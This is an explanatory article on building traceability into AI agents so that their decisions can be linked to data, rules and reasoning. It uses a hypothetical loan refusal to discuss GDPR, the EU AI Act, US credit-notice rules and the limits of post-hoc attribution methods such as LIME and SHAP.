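# Explainability by design: tracing AI agents' decisions to data, rules and reasoning

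## What it means to trace an agent's decision

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching for documents, calling other programs and sending messages. After each step, it decides what to do next. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text, and some split the work among several such models. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "agentic systems" for systems in which one or more agents plan, collaborate, review and make decisions on their own to reach a defined objective. Coding assistants are a prominent example.

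Someone will eventually ask why an agent did what it did, whether a customer whose refund it refused, an engineer who has to repair the damage, or a regulator. Explainability by design means building the agent to create the material for an answer as it makes each decision: links to the data it used, the rules that governed the decision, and the reasoning that turned data and rules into an action. The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which someone constructs afterwards using a method that played no part in the decision.

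Such links give a system what engineers call traceability. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, parts of the system and the checks that verify them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) defines it more concretely for agents, as the ability to reconstruct how an action came about, including the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) widens the scope to how people built the system and for what purpose. That history matters when the fault lies in how the system was built, but to explain a particular decision, an investigator has to start with the run that produced it.

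### From a prediction to a trajectory

Most research on explaining AI developed around models that are simpler than agents. Such a model takes an input x and returns an output y = f(x). For example, a credit-scoring model turns a row of figures into a probability of default, and explaining it usually means finding which figures raised or lowered that probability.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that an agent calls for a different unit of explanation. They write one run of an agent as a trajectory,

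τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes (a tool call, for instance) and oₜ is the observation that comes back. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence. So do many of the things people want explained, such as why the agent picked one tool over another, why it dropped a strategy, or how an early mistake travelled through later steps that were each sensible given what the agent held at the time. The material changes as well. An explanation of a trajectory has to rest on tool calls, state updates and retrieved documents, where the older methods worked on input features.

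In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) deliberately define a decision broadly, as any output that a data-processing pipeline produces after considering one or more data points. Legal definitions often also consider the effect on a person. Under the broad definition, an agent makes a decision every time it acts, and the decision a customer complains about is typically the last of many in a trajectory.

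A hypothetical lender's agent handles loan applications under the written rule "decline if debt payments exceed 40% of income". It fetches an applicant's bank statement, notes a monthly income of 3,000, and fetches a credit report that lists monthly debt payments of 1,290. It divides the payments by the income, gets 43%, compares that with the limit and declines the application.

The agent misread the statement. The applicant's income was 3,400, which puts the payments at 37.9% of income, under the limit. The observation o₀ contained 3,400, but the state s₁ contained 3,000, and every later step was correct given s₁. Someone who looks only at the final prediction, where x is the pair (3,000; 1,290) and y is "decline", will find nothing wrong with f.

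### Data, rules and reasoning

A trace to data shows which items the agent read, which version of each it used, and what it took from them. In the loan case, the trace leads from the figure 3,000 back to a particular bank statement, which shows 3,400. Nothing else in the case reveals the error, because the agent applied the right rule correctly to the figure it had, and its reasoning (payments are 43% of income, the limit is 40%, so decline) is valid. The version matters because files change. If the applicant uploads a new statement a week later, a link to just "the applicant's bank statement" leads to a document the agent never saw.

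This part of the idea predates language-model agents. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording the chain of inputs to a decision and the effects that follow from it, across all the connected systems. Provenance, a term from data management, means a structured account of which items and steps produced a result and how they connect. They worried that data passes from one organisation's systems to another's and nobody can see past the boundary. The lender has this problem with the credit report, because if the figure of 1,290 were wrong, the lender's trace would end at the agency that supplied it.

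A trace to rules identifies the policy that applied and the version in force when the agent decided. It can fail even when the decision is right. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes an agent that picks the expected action while relying on a draft policy or an expired waiver. Let G be the records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and let C be the records that the agent cites as governing its action. Sound citation requires C ⊆ G, meaning the agent cites only records that govern the case. If justifying the decision takes every record in G, completeness also requires G ⊆ C. Salas ran a small test with 13 institutional records written for it. A system that retrieved documents and acted on them directly chose every expected action, and so did versions with a separate step for judging which records applied. The systems differed in whether they cited records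 that did not govern the case.

Recording a policy's name is also weaker than recording its exact text. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for storing evidence about each decision, lets a record name the policy behind a decision but does not require a snapshot of the exact version. According to its specification, the record does not guarantee that anyone can re-evaluate the decision under the old policy. If the lender later raises its limit from 40% to 45%, an auditor who finds only "debt-to-income policy" in the record cannot work out which limit the agent applied.

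The trace to reasoning, which should show the process that turned the data and the rule into an action, is the hardest to get. When ordinary software divides 1,290 by 3,000 and compares the result with 0.40, that process is a few lines of code that anyone can run again. But if a language model weighs the data and the rule, the process is a vast numerical computation, and the agent leaves behind only some text about it.

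Existing tools seem to serve the three traces very unevenly. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, took one sample trace in each of six formats, including those of Amazon's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for agents, and checked which properties of a decision a reader could recover:

| Property of the decision | Fully recoverable | Partly | Not recoverable |
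|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy basis | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The samples were hand-made demonstrations and a single author classified them, so the counts are weak evidence about real deployments. The ordering is still plausible. Data and actions pass through the software around the model, which can log them routinely. A policy appears in the log only if somebody connects it, and readers of the log cannot inspect the model's deliberation.

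### Recorded, inferred and declared links

The links in a trace are created in different ways and deserve different amounts of trust. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, sorts them by origin.

A recorded link ("instrumented" in the survey) is one that the software running the agent logs as it occurs. When the loan agent requests the bank statement, the request passes through that software, and the software, not the model, records the file and the time.

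An inferred link comes from analysis. A log records only what happened, so it cannot show whether the income figure decided the outcome, which depends on what would have happened with a different figure. Someone has to rerun the agent with 3,400 in place of 3,000 and see whether it approves the loan, and the link is only as reliable as that experiment. Wang and colleagues point out that claims of responsibility are inferred links too. A log can establish that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

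Declared links are those the agent itself asserts, such as a citation or a stated reason. Wang and colleagues rank these lowest because a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. They include a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, in the same class because the model produced that text and nobody observed the computation behind the decision.

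This distinction is easy to miss when everything sits in one log file. If the loan agent writes "I relied on the income shown on page 2", the log proves that the agent wrote the sentence, but not that it relied on page 2, however carefully the lender stores the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) makes a similar separation. It sorts the evidence in a run into what came from the agent, such as its reflections and tool inputs, and what the environment returned, such as tool outputs. It then labels the steps where the agent acted as if a requirement were settled but the evidence did not support that. Such a comparison can catch the kind of mismatch in the loan case, where the agent used 3,000 in the division although the document store had returned 3,400.

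A recorded link shows that the agent received the bank statement, but not whether it read the statement correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish influence from support, because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it. Here the agent misread the bank statement, so the statement influenced the refusal but did not support it. Salas similarly points out that a ledger can accurately preserve a model's wrong judgement about which policy applies. A recorded link makes it possible to find such errors, but a person or another program still has to check for them.

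### Where "by design" comes from

The phrase "Explainability-by-Design" is Huynh and colleagues' deliberate echo of Privacy by Design, an approach that grew out of the 1990s movement for privacy-enhancing technologies and has since entered major legal frameworks. Privacy by Design asks engineers to build data protection into a system from the start, and Huynh and colleagues ask the same for explanations. Privacy by Design has seven principles; they list six counterparts:

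- *Proactive.* The system does not wait for a request before someone investigates how it reached a decision.
- *By default.* Every decision is potentially explainable, and the user need not do anything to make it so.
- *Embedded in the design.* Explanation is part of what the application does, as opposed to an add-on.
- *End-to-end.* It covers all information flows over the whole life of the data.
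- *Visible and transparent.* All stakeholders get explanations that address their needs, and others can audit the explanations themselves.
- *User-centric.* Explanations help end users to understand a decision and, where it applies, to act on it.

Traceability that is proactive, on by default and embedded is part of how the system works. The system produces the link whenever it makes a decision, without anyone asking for it. This matters because complaints arrive late and without warning. By the time the declined applicant writes to the lender, the lender may have replaced the old statement with a newer one, switched to another model or changed the limit. The lender also could not have known which of its thousands of refusals it would need to explain.

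Extensive logging does not by itself make a decision traceable. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, describes a "Fragmented Trace Problem". The machine-learning framework logs what the model computed, the policy engine logs which rules fired, and monitoring tools log server health, but no shared record links these logs for a single decision. A lender may therefore hold every relevant fact and still be unable to match a particular statement to a particular rule check. The schema defines a single record for each decision, covering its inputs, logic, authorisation and time. To keep up with high-volume systems, however, it reserves full evidence for high-stakes decisions, keeps fuller records of some others, and keeps only light, time-related data for the rest.

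Machine-learning researchers also use "by design" for models whose inner workings a person can read, such as small decision trees. Huynh and colleagues use the phrase for a different approach, in which an audit trail documents the people, organisations, data sets and processing steps around the model, and the model itself can remain opaque. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) defend this approach for autonomous systems generally. They argue that explaining a black-box model alone is no longer enough, because its behaviour needs explaining in the context of the whole system, and that explainability should have the same standing as any other requirement in the specification.

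Explainability by design needs some adjustment for agents. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) adopts the phrase for agents and criticises the common shortcut of having the model that made a decision write the justification for it, which yields only a declared link. Huynh and colleagues worked with simulated systems for credit-card applications and school places, in which an engineer could map the flow of data beforehand and specify what to record. An agent, however, chooses its steps as it works. It may open the credit report first, request a second statement, or hand the file to another agent, so the recording has to happen in the software that every action passes through.

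*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what such a record should hold at a minimum. For the data, the record should include the data set and its version, the passages the agent retrieved, and the versions of the model and the prompt. For the decision, it should include the source of the instruction, who adopted the decision and what power they had to override it, the verdict of the policy gate (software that checks a proposed action against written rules before it runs), and a hash of the reasoning. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text that lets a later reader check that the stored reasoning is what the agent originally wrote, but it can't show whether the agent decided that way.

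## What accountability requires of an explanation

Accountability requires more than a complete record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists three other requirements: identifiable actors, a way to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. The record supports that questioning by making actions and their justifications traceable. In the loan case, the lender has to answer for the refusal, since an agent cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. What the lender has to explain depends on who is asking.

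### Who asks, and what they need

The declined applicant wants grounds to contest or correct the decision, which are the kinds of action Huynh and colleagues expect an explanation to support. The one useful fact for this applicant is that the agent used an income of 3,000. If the applicant earns 3,400, they will spot the mistake immediately, without knowing which model the lender runs or how many documents the agent opened.

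An auditor asks whether the lender followed the rules, usually across many cases. This includes checking whether 40% was the limit in force that day and whether someone with authority approved the agent for this work. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To review the incident, compliance staff need details that are mostly of little use to the customer: which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix.

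A court has to decide between parties who disagree, and one of them wrote the explanation. The court therefore needs evidence that the other side or an independent expert can test. If the lender says the applicant's income was 3,000, the court will want the bank statement and some evidence that this is the file the agent read.

The lender's own engineers need more than "debt too high relative to income" to find the fault. They need to know at which step 3,400 in the document became 3,000 in the agent's state, and enough about the conditions to reproduce the error. Sometimes the fault lies outside the software. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, clinicians use an assistant to draft visit notes, and patients with abnormal test results get late follow-up. Reviewers of that case also need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with hardly any edits.

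### Four requirements

To meet these needs, an explanation should be specific to the decision, accurate about the process that produced it, checkable by someone other than the person giving it, and sufficient to act on.

A general explanation of how the lender assesses loans is the same for every applicant, so it cannot reveal an error in one application. Huynh and colleagues distinguish generic explanations, which an organisation can give in advance so that people can consent, from explanations that refer to the data and processing of a particular decision. The lender can write the second kind only after the decision, using what the system recorded at the time.

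Researchers call the second requirement faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. If the lender told the applicant they had not been in their job long enough, but the refusal had a different cause, the applicant might wait a year, apply again and be refused for the same reason as before. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was right. "The agent used an income of 3,000" is faithful even though the applicant earns 3,400, and a letter that gave the correct income instead would hide the error.

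An outside check matters because the lender has an interest in how the explanation turns out. The agent's own account is only a declared link, so a sceptic needs to compare it with something else, such as the recorded document or a rerun. The information needed to act on an explanation varies with the reader. An applicant who sees the ratio of 43% against a limit of 40% might pay off some debt, but seeing the income figure would lead them to dispute the decision, as they should here.

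These requirements conflict. The prompts, version numbers and tool outputs that let an expert check an explanation would overwhelm the applicant. It seems better to keep one detailed record and draw different explanations from it, as Huynh and colleagues designed their system to do. They also chose not to have generative AI write the explanations, because legally required explanations must be precise and must not mislead recipients.

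### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right to an explanation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

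The duty to explain can also apply to companies other than the lender. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, in which the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to contract with someone. If the loan agent relied heavily on an agency's score, the agency might also owe the applicant an explanation.

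The leading ruling on what such an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. A mobile operator turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, made her credit look very good, according to the Austrian court that later referred the case to the Court of Justice. Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the company disclosed nothing further, and the customer went back to court to enforce the ruling.

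The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data the company used. If the actual profiling result differed from the one the company reported to her, the company must explain the difference. The Court tied these duties to the rights in Article 22, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The judgment supports three of the requirements fairly directly: an explanation must concern the person's own case, be true of the process and let the person act.

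It also limits what a company can hand over and call an explanation. A complex formula does not suffice, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A lender could therefore not satisfy the applicant's right by sending the agent's whole trajectory. The Court suggested that for profiling of this kind it might be enough to say how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. In the loan case, such an explanation could read:

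> We used a monthly income of 3,000 and monthly debt payments of 1,290, which are 43% of that income. Our limit is 40%. With the same debt payments, we would not have declined your application under this rule if your monthly income had been 3,225 or more.

The applicant can see that 3,000 is wrong and that the true figure clears the threshold. The threshold is easy to work out because the rule is a single division (1,290 / 0.40 = 3,225). If a language model had weighed the file as a whole, the lender would have to find the threshold by experiment, and there might not be a stable one.

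The judgment gives people less help with checking a decision. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a minimum disclosure: the customer's data, the formula, the value the company assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It noted that people can check whether their personal data are correct under the general right of access, which would cover the wrong income figure. Someone whose data are correct but who suspects an error in the calculation has fewer ways to check it.

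A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or personal data about other people, must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision. The lender may therefore be able to keep an agent's prompts from the applicant, but it can't count on keeping them from the authority.

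### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists credit as a high-risk use, so the lender would probably have to comply.

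Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Ojewale and colleagues interpret this as letting regulators verify that a system kept to its intended purpose and met its obligations. Such logs are more useful to an auditor than to a loan applicant. The article does not expressly require them to include the rule or reasoning behind each decision, so a lender could log every tool call and still struggle to explain why the agent refused a particular loan.

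None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

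*Article 86* contains the Act's own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help a loan applicant even if an officer signed the refusal on the agent's recommendation.

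Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the Omnibus did not amend it or move its date. The postponement covers parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

It is unclear from the Act's text how far the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies before December 2027. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those that lawmakers postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless the design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A lender could therefore argue that it does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers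 postponed many other provisions but not this right.

Even at its strongest, the right in Article 86 may add little. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published an analysis arguing that it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only certain high-risk systems.

### Specific reasons in US credit law

American lenders have had to explain credit denials for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that declines a consumer's completed application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Lenders cannot just say that the applicant fell short of their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

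So US law requires specific and true reasons but few details. The commentary does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender in the example could truthfully give a reason from the regulation's sample form, "excessive obligations in relation to income". The applicant would learn that the ratio was the problem, but not that the agent had used the wrong income. The European explanation above would expose the mistake in one sentence.

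The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons even if the model is opaque. It also said that ticking the nearest item on the sample form is no defence if that item does not reflect the real reason. The circulars are guidance and the bureau can withdraw them, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

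### When nobody can check the score

In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a case about scores that teachers had no means of testing. The school district used a statistical system to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and low scores could count towards dismissal. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its code and methods as trade secrets. The teachers could not recompute their scores, and their expert could not replicate them with the access he got. The district did not verify the scores.

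The judge observed that a score might be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a data-entry mistake or a bug in the code. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. So a teacher could know that an input was wrong and still have no practical way to get the score fixed.

The judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He treated trade secrets differently from the way the European court later did. SAS could keep its secrets, but if a public body's use of a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers unless the teachers could verify them.

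The case is a limited precedent because it ended without a trial, most of the teachers' other claims failed, and constitutional due process binds public employers, whereas the lender is a private company. Still, it shows most clearly why checkability belongs on the list, since each teacher had an individual score but no one could show whether it was correct.

The Houston scores lacked auditability, which means producing and preserving enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge what a system did. Researchers, companies and government institutes that took part in an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 made auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They placed it under design and development, next to least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and traceable identity, and put legibility and human oversight under operation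 and monitoring. That division makes sense, because people can improve how they present evidence after a system is running but cannot recover evidence that it never recorded. The participants also warned that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and trustworthy, since responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

### Justification and redress

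Some critics think the focus on explanation is misplaced. A person who has lost out wants to know whether the decision was justified, and wants it put right if it was not. An account of what caused the decision may not help with either. The lender could trace a refusal perfectly to an unfair rule, and the applicant would be no better off. Explanations also leave errors to be found by individuals, who may have little time or expertise. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a similar argument in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), warning that the search for a right to an explanation could distract from more useful remedies.

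The loan example partly supports them. The applicant could ask for a human review, and a loan officer could read 3,400 on the statement, calculate 37.9% and approve the loan without finding out why the agent had got it wrong. For a single applicant with a simple complaint, a good appeals process may well be more useful than a good trace.

Consumer advocates answer that people often can't obtain redress without knowing the reasons for a decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that consumers cannot challenge an unfair or erroneous decision if they cannot see why it went against them. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) likewise calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. The applicant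 would be more likely to ask for a review after seeing the figure of 3,000.

A trace can also help with justification by showing that the agent applied the 40% limit, so that the argument is about the right rule. It cannot show whether that limit is fair. Without a trace, the lender could defend the refusal with a respectable reason that played no part in it. Such a reason might justify refusing someone, but the applicant is entitled to ask whether it was the lender's reason at the time.

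Tracing decisions to their source documents offers redress to people who never complain, and they benefit more than those who do. Suppose a lender's agent misread an applicant's income because a bank had changed the layout of its statements. A human review of that applicant's complaint would fix one loan and leave the cause in place. If the lender had recorded which document each decision relied on, it could find every application that used a statement in the new layout, check the incomes the agent had read against the statements, and reopen the refusals that were wrong.

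## Why explanations produced after the decision fall short

A lender that kept no trace of a refusal can still build an explanation afterwards by feeding its model altered versions of the application and watching how the output changes. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods of this kind, give each factor in an application a score for its influence on the output. Organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use these scores to justify decisions to the people affected and to show regulators that they comply with the law.

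### How LIME and SHAP score the factors

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it around a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For an applicant with an income of 3,000, they might show that each extra 100 of income lowers the probability of refusal by two percentage points. The formula holds only for similar applications, and the user decides how similar the copies have to be.

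SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The players here are the factors, and the winnings are the model's output. The score of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of factors and the sum runs over every group S of factors that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when it has the applicant's true values only for the factors in S. The right-hand bracket is therefore what factor i adds when it joins the group, and the fraction weights the groups so that φᵢ is the average addition over all the orders in which the factors could join.

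A model cannot run with blank fields, so SHAP usually fills in the factors outside S with values from other people's records, known as background data, and averages the results (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). The exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) groups for each of the d factors, which is more than half a million per factor for an application with 20 factors, so the software usually works from a sample of these groups.

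Two hypothetical lenders show what such scores leave out. One declines an applicant only if income is low and debt is high. The other declines if either is true. The applicant in question has a low income and high debt, and the background is a single person with neither problem. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the values are:

| Applicant's true values in S | v(S) if the lender requires both problems | v(S) if either is enough |
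|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Income and debt | 1 | 1 |

The factor added second contributes the full 1 at the first lender, while the factor added first does so at the second lender. Each factor comes first in one of the two possible orders, so income and debt score 0.5 each at both lenders. The explanations are identical, even though the applicant could get a loan from the first lender by fixing one problem but would have to fix both for the second.

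The tie depends on the background. If half the people in it had low incomes and, independently, half had high debts, each factor would score 0.375 at the first lender and 0.125 at the second. But the applicant still couldn't tell from either score how many problems to fix. A lender can also change its explanation just by comparing the applicant with different people.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) works through the same pair of rules and adds a case in which an irrelevant factor gets the highest score. The model adds up points from three factors, and the system acts if the total reaches 1. The total is 22, and the Shapley scores are 6, 6 and 10. Removing the factor that scored 10 leaves a total of 2, still over the threshold, so that factor had no effect on the decision. It did, however, have a large effect on the model's output,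 which people normally use SHAP to explain.

They propose counterfactual explanations instead. They define one as a set of inputs that would change the decision if their values were different, and that contains no smaller set that would do the same. They tested these explanations on 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, using a simulated system that refused anyone with a predicted probability of default above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals they display. For one of these, a request for $28,000, they found six counterfactual explanations. For example, the system would have approved the loan if the amount had been average, about $16,000 lower, or if the applicant had had an average income and a credit history of average length.

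This is close to the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and it is far more useful to an applicant than a ranking. But it is still post hoc, and someone has to choose which of the six to send.

### Different methods and different runs

People who use these tools have known for years that they conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

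Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven factors, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. When ranking the words in news articles, most pairs agreed on less than a tenth of the top 11 positions. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, when they scored patches of an image instead of single pixels.

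Some of this conflict is harmless, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP contribution measure different things. Nearly all of the data scientists said that the raw values were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which factors mattered most and had no good way to resolve disagreements. In a follow-up study with about two dozen researchers and practitioners, 86% of the responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

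*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare practitioners the confusion of conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can be wrong in the same way.

Using a single method does not remove the problem either. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same case, changing only the random sample of background data, and found that the explanation could change completely. In their example, a model refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. One run lists the top three factors as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another lists savings, current account and credit history.

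They measured how often this happens on four data sets, with 100 background records and five runs for each case. On two small data sets, one of them about credit, the leading factor stayed the same in roughly 96% of runs for one type of neural network. On a larger credit data set, the same type of network had a different leading factor in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling technique reduced this to 32.0%. A standard measure of numerical distance detected almost none of the change, because several factors had such similar scores that a tiny shift was enough to reorder them. Confident predictions were not reliably more stable than borderline ones.

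More computing helps, but it is slow. A single run explaining 9,000 cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and they needed five runs to see the variation. A lender could also compress the background data into a few typical applicants, which makes the runs agree much more. But Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting explanations often differed sharply from those they got with the full background. On the larger credit data set, at least 78% of the comparisons had clearly different top factors. Running the compressed version twice would not reveal this problem, because the two runs would match each other.

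### What no amount of sampling can fix

Even an exact SHAP score may not show whether a higher income would help, which an applicant is likely to want to know. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over the background data. If income is the model's only input, its score is that entire difference. When the model gives the applicant a 0.7 chance of approval and the average is 0.5, income scores +0.2, regardless of whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chance.

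*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference just described. It is linear if, when the model is a plain sum of separate functions, one for each factor, each factor gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, are both complete and linear.

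Suppose someone uses the score to test a claim such as "raising this applicant's income raises the chance of approval" against a rival claim. Specificity is the probability of keeping the claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the rival is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Using the score to judge how a model behaves near the applicant is not guaranteed to work better than tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by construction. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, they can build a model that has both by adjusting what it does for applicants far away. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and receive the same score.

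The theorem is about the least favourable model, and real models could be better behaved. It also requires a fairly flexible class of models, which includes typical neural networks but not linear models, for which most of these methods work correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 examples per data set, they moved one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded what the model did, and checked whether the scores would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the immediate neighbourhood of an example sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

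*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler models, where a single group of correlated factors is enough to make scoring factors one by one impossible. It proposes scoring groups of factors together instead. For a loan, the loan amount and the monthly instalment might share one score.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more basic remedy, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then query the model until you have the answer. In one of their examples, where the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether the model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs. The test catches over 90% of real sensitivities and raises no false alarms. Ordinary software can handle that many queries, but for an agent each one could mean repeating an entire run.

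### Choosing among defensible explanations

The choice of model is another source of variation. Researchers call it "multiplicity" when several models perform about equally well overall but behave differently in other ways. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) formally defines two models h₁ and h₂ as exhibiting multiplicity if they differ by at most some small ε on every chosen measure of performance but by more than a set threshold on another measure, such as individual predictions, explanations or fairness.

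Hwang and colleagues retrained the same type of model with different random seeds and measured how the explanations changed. On their smaller data sets, including one with 988 loan applicants, retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did.

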